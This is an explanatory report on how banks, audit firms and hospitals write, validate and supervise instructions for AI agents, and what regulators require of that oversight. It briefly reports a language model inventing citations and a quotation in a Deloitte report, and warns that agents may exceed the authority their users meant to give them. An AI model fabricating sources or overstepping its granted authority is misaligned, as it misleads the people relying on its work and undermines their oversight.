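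In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm did a consulting review, under a contract worth about A$440,000, of a government system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the published report cited works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

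Discovering that these works did not exist required only the time to look up each reference, not professional judgment. Software could have searched a library catalogue for every title and held the report back until someone had explained the missing ones. The firm's review missed the errors, and an outsider who knew the literature found them after the report was published. Such an outsider would not see a confidential audit file and so could not catch errors in it.

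### How errors come to light in the two professions

Medicine and audit both contain work that is easy to check and work that is not, but they differ in who is in a position to notice a mistake:

| | Medicine | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| When an error shows | Sometimes within hours, if a nurse or patient questions a dose; a missed finding may take years | Often only when the company corrects its accounts or fails, or an inspector reopens the file |
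| Who signs | Usually a clinician who is treating the patient | A partner, for an opinion based on many people's work |
| How to establish the right answer | The record settles what a doctor prescribed; later tests may settle a diagnosis | An invoice may settle a transaction; an estimate can remain open to argument |

A hospital can therefore collect corrections during ordinary work, as Stanford does, and use them as test cases within weeks. An audit firm that waits for its errors to surface will have few cases to learn from, and those will come mostly from companies that got into trouble. It could instead test an agent on closed audits in which its staff found errors, or on copies of old files with errors planted in them.

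The people who sign off in hospitals and audit firms also have different information. A doctor who has examined the patient may notice that a summary describes the wrong leg. An audit partner may see only a manager's summary of work an agent did on thousands of transactions, so the firm depends more on the people who check the agent's work earlier.

Estimates are the hardest part of an audit to turn into test cases, because even the eventual outcome may not show whether an estimate was reasonable. If a company sets aside $10 million for a lawsuit and later loses $30 million, the estimate may still have been reasonable on the evidence available when the auditor accepted it. To test an agent on such a case, the audit firm should give several experienced auditors the original evidence without telling them how the lawsuit ended, and record the range of estimates they would have accepted.

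## Barriers that professionals report

Banks, hospitals and audit firms seldom publish accounts of the agents their staff gave up on, so evidence of why they did has to come from interviews and surveys. Most of these cover AI in general, and no large survey appears to have covered what stops professionals from writing an agent's instructions or checking its work. Several surveys find that skills and usable data are lacking. The evidence on confidentiality is more detailed but comes from fewer people, and the evidence on incentives comes mainly from experiments outside the regulated professions. Almost nobody has studied who keeps an agent's instructions up to date.

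### Data, skills and training

The most useful list of barriers is in Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), which covers 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, about 30% of them in financial services. They could tick any challenges or risks their organisation had encountered in using AI for ethics and compliance tasks:

| Challenge | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
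| Data quality or data access | 66% |
| Lack of AI expertise | 54% |
| Poor integration with current systems | 49% |
| Training | 47% |
| Data privacy and security | 46% |
| Unmanaged use by employees | 42% |
| Missing or inconsistent AI policies | 29% |
| Employee resistance | 16% |

The top answer combines two problems that need different fixes. If an agent can't open the shareholder register, an engineer has to connect the agent to it, but if the register is out of date, the bank needs a better source. "Lack of AI expertise" is also vague, because a team might lack engineers or compliance officers who can write clear instructions. The percentages apparently count all 193 respondents. About 30% of compliance teams were not yet using AI, so some respondents may have chosen problems they only expected to have. The survey's sponsor, konaAI, sells compliance software.

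Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked 148 financial institutions what would most help their AI or machine learning strategy, and 58.8% chose regulatory guidance, ahead of technical training at 45.9%. In the compliance survey, only 27% selected regulatory uncertainty as a problem. The two surveys asked different questions, and people may want guidance without regarding its absence as an obstacle. The Wolters Kluwer question also covered machine learning, which includes the credit-scoring models that banks have used for years, and the company sells regulatory compliance products.

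*Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, from the Internal Audit Foundation, surveyed 373 North American internal audit leaders about preparing for criminals who use AI. Of these leaders, 57% cited a lack of suitable tools and 55% a lack of skilled staff. An audit team could lack software for detecting forged invoices and still have everything it needs to write a skill, so these figures don't measure barriers to specifying AI agents. AuditBoard, which co-sponsored the survey, sells audit software.

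Auditors are using AI anyway, often on their own. In a May webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives, about half reported individual, ad hoc use, and only 15% had defined, organised uses (Gartner, 2026). In another poll, of 743 audit professionals, 60% used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, but only 30% used it for audit testing (Gartner, 2026). If an auditor's best instructions stay in a private chat, colleagues can't reuse them and nobody tests them.

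Despite these complaints, 68% of chief ethics and compliance officers in a KPMG survey (2026) described their view of AI as "mixed, leaning positive".

### Confidentiality and altered inputs

Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 professionals about their recent work with language models. The participants came from eight industries, including law, healthcare and finance, and each had at least three years' experience. The researchers recruited them between July and September 2024 and interviewed them in Chinese for 45 to 60 minutes. They sought out people under heavy compliance pressure, whose worries are probably stronger than average.

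Participants worried most that confidential information would leak, perhaps by becoming part of a later model's training data. A management consultant feared losing the client and the credibility built over a career. Participants also worried about copyright and about being liable for invented facts. A corporate lawyer described working in a "gray area" because the company had no formal AI policy yet.

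Participants in Hu and colleagues' study protected themselves by deleting or changing names, making their prompts vaguer and treating every output as an unverified draft. Checking the outputs could cancel out the benefit of using AI. One analyst said, "This isn't improving efficiency; it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload." Hu and colleagues do not report how many participants used each workaround, and they relied on what participants remembered instead of watching them work.

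Workarounds like these can also introduce errors into an agent's specification. Suppose a compliance officer pastes an old client file into a chatbot and asks it to draft the ownership rule. To protect the client, the officer replaces every company's name with "the company". The file then no longer shows whether the company in the shareholder register is the one in the trust deed, so the model can't trace the chain of ownership. If the officer also changes a 26% holding to 20%, the approved answer, "verify identity", is no longer correct for the altered file. An agent that correctly applied the 25% threshold would fail a test case made from that file.

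Leaving out details does damage that is harder to notice. An officer who remembers three troublesome clients might write "be careful with family trusts" because naming the country and the structure could identify the clients. The agent then can't tell those trusts from others. It may refer every trust or none, and a reviewer may blame the model rather than the instruction.

The officer can limit the damage by using consistent false names, such as Company A and Company B, and by checking that no altered figure crosses a threshold. An approved system that may lawfully hold client data is better, because the officer can then use the real file. The finished skill also needs protection, because a money launderer could learn from it which files the bank approves with little scrutiny.

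Many firms have introduced secure tools since those interviews, but 62% of audit, governance and IT decision-makers were still concerned about employees putting sensitive data into AI tools (Corporate Compliance Insights, *59% of Audit, GRC & IT Leaders Concerned About Shadow AI*, 2026). The figure comes from Optro, formerly AuditBoard, and does not measure actual leaks.

### Unapproved tools in hospitals

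Staff who find the approved tools too slow or too limited may use others. For *Shadow AI* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical information tools, commissioned a survey in December 2025 of 518 people in US hospitals and health systems (256 healthcare providers and 262 administrators). Of these, 17% admitted using an unauthorised AI tool at work. Among the providers who had, the main reason was a faster workflow for 45% and a better tool than the approved ones for 24%. These figures on reasons come from a small group, because only about 88 respondents had used such a tool and some of them were administrators.

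The survey's headline figure, 40%, is harder to interpret because three accounts describe it differently. Wolters Kluwer's announcement describes it as the share of people who had encountered an unauthorised tool in their organisation. PharmiWeb's *Wolters Kluwer survey highlights threat of "shadow AI" in healthcare* (2026) describes it as the share who had encountered *other people* using one. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* describes it as the share who saw a tool but did not use it. If EMARKETER's description is right, the 17% who used an unapproved tool are additional to the 40%, so 57% of respondents had seen or used one. If the 40% already includes the users, the total is 40%.

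Only 9% of providers were actively involved in developing AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators. The people who know what clinical work requires therefore had little say in which tools were approved for it. If a doctor writes good instructions in an unapproved tool, the hospital has no log of what the tool did with them and can't add the doctor's corrections to its test cases.

### Time

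Turning judgment into test cases takes time. An officer who marks 100 old assessments at ten minutes each needs about 17 hours, not counting time to discuss disagreements. BNY gives staff 40 paid hours for its course on building agents, but the surveys do not show how many employers set aside any time for this work.

In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 43% of audit leaders cited insufficient time, though again as an obstacle to preparing for AI-enabled fraud. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of internal audit leaders lost staff in 2025, up from 11% the year before. According to the IIA's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less*, the staffing survey took place between October and December 2025. Both surveys had 373 respondents from the same profession and region in the same quarter, so the respondents may well be the same people. If so, the two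 results are not independent evidence of a shortage of time.

### Why an expert might hold back

Experts who write down scarce knowledge may make it easier for their employer to manage without them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) presents a two-period mathematical model of this problem. In the first period, workers decide how much knowledge to reveal, and the firm uses it to build an AI system. In the second, the firm can fall back on that system when it bargains over wages.

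Suppose an officer's work is worth 100 a year to a bank, and the two split that value equally, 50 each. The officer then writes a skill that lets an agent produce 60 alone. The bank would now lose only 40 if the officer left, so the officer's half falls to 20. This simple example ignores other employers, who might pay more for someone who can build such an agent. In the model, workers who foresee this loss of pay withhold knowledge, which lowers output immediately and makes the AI system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than it would be without AI.

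Giving each worker the right to sell their own data may not solve the problem, although 70% of the workers asked supported the idea. If two officers know the same things, the bank needs to buy from only one, so neither can charge much. Cullen and colleagues conclude that workers would do better by bargaining together, though the researchers' model leaves out disagreements within the group.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the 2026 version of an experiment on whether people hold back data that could train AI, with 971 participants from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that records of workers' behaviour can train AI. In that group, 41% refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of those who watched a similar video without the explanation.

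Survey answers are very different from a compliance officer's judgment. The 2025 draft, based on 1,039 US workers, has a closer measure. Among participants who had useful work information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those who had seen the explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. This effect is much smaller, and it concerns what people said they would do.

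Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the real decision in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They asked 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management to work through a simulated task, such as negotiating a discount that exceeded their authority. A model turned each person's answers, reasoning and conversations into a draft skill, which the person could correct. The researchers then asked the participants whether an organisation could keep the material for reuse by other professionals or AI systems.

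| | Reuse by people | Reuse by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to share | 30 of 31 (96.8%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
| Expected to lose influence as an expert (1–7) | 3.10 | 4.07 |
| Would share more readily if credited (1–7) | 4.97 | 6.07 |
| Would share more readily with continuing control (1–7) | 5.26 | 6.03 |

Most people still agreed to share with AI. If one more person in that group had agreed, the difference in sharing would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five people in the AI group said they feared being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Credit scored highly, but some participants preferred to stay anonymous, so a bank should not assume every expert wants their name on a skill.

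None of the participants had a job at stake or did regulated work as part of the study. A doctor might share more freely out of duty to patients, while a compliance officer might share less because a mistake in the skill could be traced to its author.

An employer may also try to collect employees' expertise without asking them for it. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes colleague.skill, an open-source agent that imports data from workplace messaging apps. A researcher in Shanghai built it to preserve his team's institutional memory. Such a system misses much of people's tacit knowledge because it can learn only from what they write down. People who distrust it can also move their conversations off the apps it draws on.

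### A trial of credit for building agents

If experts hold back because they have nothing to gain, giving them credit might change their minds. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), registered in July 2026, describes a trial of this idea at a large consulting firm. The firm planned to invite about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge.

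Half the teams can earn credit for their agents through recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The other half are not offered credit or told that others are. Separately, the firm tells half the individuals that it may combine similar agents and divide any credit among the creators in proportion to their contributions. It tells the rest that their agents will compete.

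The main outcome is whether an employee signs up. Employees can also make their decision depend on how many similar colleagues take part. Someone might refuse to be the first to hand over the team's knowledge, but see no point in refusing once five colleagues have handed it over. The researchers also plan to measure how much time and data people put into their agents, and to ask who should have access to the agents.

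The sign-up period was due to end on 6 August, and the trial runs until July 2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expected 10–20% of employees to respond, or 500 to 1,000 people. The smallest difference in sign-ups the trial could then reliably detect is roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, or somewhat larger if teammates tend to answer alike.

A positive result would show that the whole package of credit persuades people to take part, but not whether promotion mattered more than intellectual property. It would also be weak evidence of quality, because employees attracted by a promotion might contribute only enough to qualify, and the registered outcomes do not include how well the agents work.

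### Who keeps the instructions up to date

No survey described here asked who revises an agent's instructions after launch. The work differs according to what has changed:

| Change | Example in the ownership check | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Law | From July 2027, EU law counts a holding of exactly 25% | An officer corrects the skill and the approved answers; an engineer corrects the script |
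| The firm's policy | The bank decides to refer foundations as well as trusts | An officer rewrites the stop condition and adds test cases |
| Model | The supplier replaces the model, but the instructions stay the same | An engineer reruns the test cases, and an officer judges any answers that differ |

A change of model is the easiest change to miss because nobody has edited anything. A change in the law is easier to notice, but the old threshold may remain in a script, a reference document or a colleague's private copy. The bank could reduce the risk by recording each rule's source, naming a person responsible for the rule, and having a replacement ready for when that person leaves.

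Some of Song and colleagues' participants wanted to manage their contributions themselves. One asked to be notified whenever someone used their contribution, so that they could correct outdated information. Another wanted to be able to withdraw permission at any time. A bank that promises this right needs a plan for when instructions are withdrawn, because an agent that suddenly loses its instructions on how to handle trusts might start clearing them.

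Software can help by keeping old versions. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), the paper on the Shanghai system, describes skills that people can inspect, correct and roll back. But if an officer restores a version from June 2027 to undo a bad edit made in August, the old ownership threshold returns too. The bank should therefore run its current test cases after every rollback and every edit.

### Whether removing a barrier improves the agent

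Professionals can report what frustrates them, but they can't report how well an agent would have worked if that barrier were gone. Training might lead officers to write much longer skills, and much longer skills did not help agents in SkillsBench. A secure workspace would probably encourage officers to include the facts they now leave out, but nobody appears to have measured how much that improves an agent's work.

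Interviews can also miss the people a barrier has stopped completely. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, chose 15 professionals partly because they used AI often, so someone who tried an agent once and gave up would not have qualified.

Other barriers are embarrassing to admit. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when others could observe them, and their performance suffered. They had some reason to be cautious, since adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than giving one more wrong answer. Few auditors would say in a survey that they ignored an agent's advice to look confident in their own judgment, even if that was the reason.

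A bank could test a barrier, such as lack of time, by removing it for some officers and not others. It might give ten protected hours to a randomly chosen half, then have every officer revise the same skill. An engineer would run each version on client files the officers had not seen, and experienced colleagues would mark the results without knowing who wrote which version. If both groups' versions did equally well, the bank would have reason to try something other than more time, such as access to better data.

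## What laws, regulators and professional standards require

Once a compliance officer has written a good skill, the bank's regulators will want to know who supervises the agent, what that person can do when it goes wrong, and who besides the officer has tested it. The requirements differ between banking, audit and medicine, partly because lawmakers wrote most of the rules before agents existed.

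### What the EU AI Act requires of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act has detailed oversight rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or sorting job applications. The rules cover an agent that advises whether to lend to an individual, but probably not the KYC agent, because checking who owns a corporate client is not on the list.

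The Act distinguishes the *provider*, generally the organisation that develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What this might mean for a lending agent |
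|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | The supervisor knows that it misreads handwritten payslips and sees a daily count of refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The supervisor sees how many planted errors reviewers missed last month |
| Interpret its output correctly | The supervisor knows whether "high risk" means a likely default or a missing document |
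| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The supervisor can approve a loan that the agent advised refusing |
| Intervene or stop it safely | The supervisor can halt a batch without leaving decisions half recorded |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is easy to neglect. For example, a junior analyst may see that a refusal is wrong but need a manager's permission to reverse it. Support presumably includes enough time, although the article doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee.

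Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them.

A much weaker duty covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 4, under which firms must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general course might satisfy Article 4, but completing it would be poor evidence of competence to oversee lending decisions.

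The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The rules will cover a system already in use on those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Firms often revise agents' instructions, so they will need to decide which revisions count as significant design changes. Giving an agent a new purpose probably counts, but correcting a threshold probably doesn't.

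### How an instruction can change a firm's legal position

A firm that only uses AI can become a provider by writing instructions for it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this happens if the firm changes the purpose of an existing system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs.

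The firm would then have to assess the system's risks, write technical documentation, declare that the system complies and register it. A recruiter could trigger these obligations without realising it by giving a general-purpose assistant a page of instructions. Data Protection Report advises firms to prevent this with policies and, ideally, technical controls.

Small differences in an AI system's instructions can change which rules apply to it. Data Protection Report describes a system that writes job descriptions for recruitment. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, the system may be exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a "narrow procedural task". The exemption does not apply if the system works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job. The expert who writes the instructions should therefore have a lawyer read them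 if the system's purpose is close to any on the Annex III list.

Requiring a person to approve every output does not remove a system's high-risk status, because it does not change the system's purpose. The requirement may help show that the system only does preparatory work, but it is not enough on its own for an exemption.

A firm that becomes a provider may also get little help from its supplier, the original provider. The supplier must normally share documentation and known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank should check the supplier's terms before an expert spends weeks on the instructions.

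### Whether a bank's instruction file is a model

Banks use *model risk management* to limit the harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. It was designed for calculations such as the probability that a borrower will default, so it is unclear whether it covers a compliance officer's skill.

US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

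Almost nothing in the ownership check is a model by this definition. The skill is text, the script that multiplies shareholdings does arithmetic, and the language model that reads the documents is generative AI. If the agent also used a statistical risk score for the client, that score would probably be a model.

The bank must still control the agent despite the exclusion. The same footnote leaves the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

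Compliance teams now have less specific guidance than before. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. It also announced that regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June 2026 regulators were questioning banks about AI but not yet telling them what to do. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) adds that the OCC recognises the industry is still working out how to validate AI systems.

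Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model more broadly in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. A model's inputs and outputs can be qualitative, so an agent that writes risk assessments could count. The PRA also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. An international bank might therefore have an agent that counts as a model in Britain but not in the US.

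The label affects who tests the skill and what they are likely to miss:

| If the bank treats the skill as | Usual checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure | The head of compliance approves the wording, and internal auditors later check that staff follow it | How the agent interprets the wording |
| Software | Engineers control versions and access, and test each change against the requirements | Whether the requirements are right |
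| Part of a model | Independent validators examine the design, compare outputs with real outcomes and monitor performance | Errors in a subject the validators don't know well |

The bank can have the head of compliance approve the text, engineers test the script, and validators test the complete agent. Validators need to test the complete agent because the same skill can perform differently with another model or harness, as SkillsBench found.

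Validation takes a lot of expert time. To be 95% confident that an agent mishandles fewer than 1% of files, validators need to check about 299 random files and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An expert has to establish the right answer for each file.

Nobody can repeat that for every edited sentence. The bank could instead rerun its saved test cases after each edit and require a fresh sample when someone changes the model, a threshold, an exception or a stop condition. These larger changes need new cases because the author has probably adjusted the skill until it passes the saved ones.

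### Controls on tools that staff build

Banks already have rules for *end-user computing*, which means spreadsheets and small databases that staff build without the technology department. In its 2013 principles on risk data, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, said it expects large banks to have policies and controls for these tools. A typical policy requires staff to register important tools, name an owner for each, restrict who can edit them, keep old versions and have a second person test changes.

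All of these controls would suit a skill, but the register also needs to record the model and harness, because a change to either should trigger a test.

Controls should also get stricter as more people rely on a tool, as Duke's do. A skill that a whole department uses to clear clients needs controls closer to BNY's sixteen steps. JPMorgan's faulty risk measure relied on a spreadsheet, which shows why controls should depend on how a tool is used, however simple its technology.

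### What FINRA expects of US brokers

FINRA's existing rules require brokerage firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and there is no separate FINRA rulebook for agents. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. A firm that ignored these suggestions might find it hard to show that its supervision was reasonable.

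Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority their user meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make results hard to trace. Enforced checks can limit an agent's authority, and logs can make its actions easier to trace.

Some firms may also use AI to supervise their staff, for example to screen brokers' messages for misconduct. These firms' policies may need to address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, according to DLA Piper (2025). The law firm interprets FINRA's 2026 report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or quality-control testing. A skill that specifies which messages the agent should flag is arguably part of the firm's supervisory procedures. If the skill includes "unusual promises" without defining them, the agent is badly instructed and the firm's procedures have a weakness.

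FINRA is still paying attention to AI agents. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the regulator wants firms to tighten their controls on AI in 2027.

### Who can validate an expert's instructions

The US banking guidance calls for *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. All three are hard to find in one person when the subject is a specialist's judgment. For a skill about family trusts, the people who know as much as its author may work for the author, and the independent validation team may know much more about statistics than about trusts.

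Suppose the author has told the agent to clear family trusts that a regulated trustee manages. A validator can confirm that the agent follows this instruction in all 299 test files without knowing that the trustees in one country do little checking of their own. The validation report would be accurate, but the bank would still clear risky clients.

The guidance allows some flexibility because it gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to organisational structure. A bank could borrow a compliance officer from another country's office who had no part in writing the skill and does not report to its author. The validator would choose a set of files and keep them from the skill's author. The officer would decide the right outcome for each file without seeing the agent's answers, and the validator would then compare the officer's answers with the agent's.

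The validator can also do a good deal without specialist knowledge:

- change one fact in a file, such as a shareholding of 24% to 26%, and check that the result changes when it should
- remove a required document and see whether the agent stops
- run the same file ten times and look for different answers
- ask the author for the source of each rule and note which ones rest only on experience

Rules that rest only on experience deserve most of the second expert's time. For models that depend heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends comparing results with real outcomes to assess the quality of that judgment. Outcomes are a good test for an agent that predicts loan defaults, since a borrower eventually repays or doesn't, but a much weaker test for client checks, because an undetected money launderer looks the same in the records as an honest client.

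If the author and the second expert still disagree, the head of compliance has to decide how much risk the bank accepts and record the reason. The validator should not settle the disagreement by siding with whoever is more confident, but needs enough authority to keep the agent out of use until the head of compliance has recorded a decision.

### Supervising and documenting an audit

Audit standards already make one person responsible for work that others do. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. The partner, or the people who assist with supervision, must explain the work to team members and review whether the work met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions.

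How closely a partner supervises each person depends partly on that person's knowledge, skill and ability. An agent has no training record or qualifications, so the nearest equivalent is its results on test cases similar to the work it will do. A partner who has only seen a supplier's demonstration has little basis for supervising the agent lightly.

The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Suppose an agent compares 40,000 sales with invoices and flags 120, and an auditor dismisses 117 of the flags. The agent's log may record every comparison, but the auditor must also document why they accepted, for instance, a December sale with an invoice dated 2 January.

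The British standards are similar. ISA (UK) 220 makes the engagement partner responsible for direction, supervision and review, and its guidance lists automation bias among the threats to an auditor's judgment. ISA (UK) 230 requires auditors to document the significant judgments behind their conclusions. An auditor who writes only "agent output reviewed" has recorded the review but not those judgments.

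In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, a category that includes AI. The firms had procedures for approving tools before use, but they did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. Some counted how many teams used a tool, mainly to manage licences.

The review predates much of the current use of agents, and firms may have begun measuring quality since then. It is still the best evidence that approval and usage figures are a poor guide to results. Firms would learn more from tests on closed audits.

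### When a clinician's prompt becomes a medical device

A doctor can give a general-purpose model a medical purpose just by writing a reusable prompt. In the United States and the EU, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A prompt that recommends a treatment is therefore more likely to make the software a medical device than one that formats a letter, even if both run on the same model.

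US law excludes some *clinical decision support*, software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device if it displays or analyses medical information, makes recommendations to a health professional and lets that professional independently review the reasons. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. Applied to saved prompts, the rules probably work out as follows:

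| What the prompt asks the model to do | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Summarise an admission for a doctor, with a source for every claim | Not a device |
| Rank possible diagnoses for a doctor and give the evidence for each | Not a device if the doctor can check the basis independently |
| Look for a tumour in a scan | A device, because it analyses a medical image |
| Tell a patient whether to change a dose | A device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals |

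Husum and Hügle's Medical Council skill ranks diagnoses, which is the difficult case. A doctor can check its recommendation if the output cites the patient's test results and a published guideline, but not if it only says that six simulated specialists agreed. Prompt writers should therefore require evidence that the doctor can look up.

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its approach, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The FDA does not appear to have published any decision about a prompt that a clinician wrote.

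In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an outside assessment as a medical device. If it uses AI, it will usually also be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. The Medical Devices Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own use under lighter rules, but the hospital must have a quality management system, show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and not transfer the device to another organisation.

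Sharing a prompt can therefore change its legal position, even if the text stays the same. US rules exempt doctors from registering as manufacturers if they make devices solely for their own practice. A rheumatologist who posts a diagnostic skill online for colleagues elsewhere may lose that exemption, and a European hospital that sends its skill to another hospital may lose the lighter treatment. Hospitals that encourage staff to share prompts need someone to check each prompt's purpose before it is shared, much as Duke reviews a SmartTask before launching it more widely.

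### Whether naming a supervisor adds control

Many of these rules depend on a responsible person. One objection is that firms will appoint someone to take the blame and change nothing else. Suppose a bank makes one officer responsible for 240 files checked by an AI agent each day, which leaves two minutes per file in an eight-hour day. If the agent clears a criminal's company, the bank can point to the officer's signature, although nobody could have read the file in that time.

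Some people who advise firms on the AI Act support the objection. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". In the experiments on review, even trained professionals missed many errors, which supports the complaint.

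Regulators say that a firm cannot hand its responsibility to the reviewer. In November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Under existing British law, the FCA can also penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. That gives a manager with a budget a reason to hire more reviewers or slow the agent down.

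The AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must build in the means to override and stop the system, and the deployer must ensure that the supervisor has competence, authority and support. A bank would not meet these requirements by appointing the officer with 240 files and no power to pause the agent.

This is a good reply to the claim that the rules *only* assign blame, but it does not show that supervisors who meet the requirements catch enough errors. None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate. An inspector could test a bank's arrangements by asking how long the officer spends on each file, how many planted errors they catch, and how often they have reversed a result or stopped the agent. The inspector should also ask what happened the last time the officer requested a change to the skill. If the request is still waiting, the officer is probably correcting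 the same mistake by hand every week.
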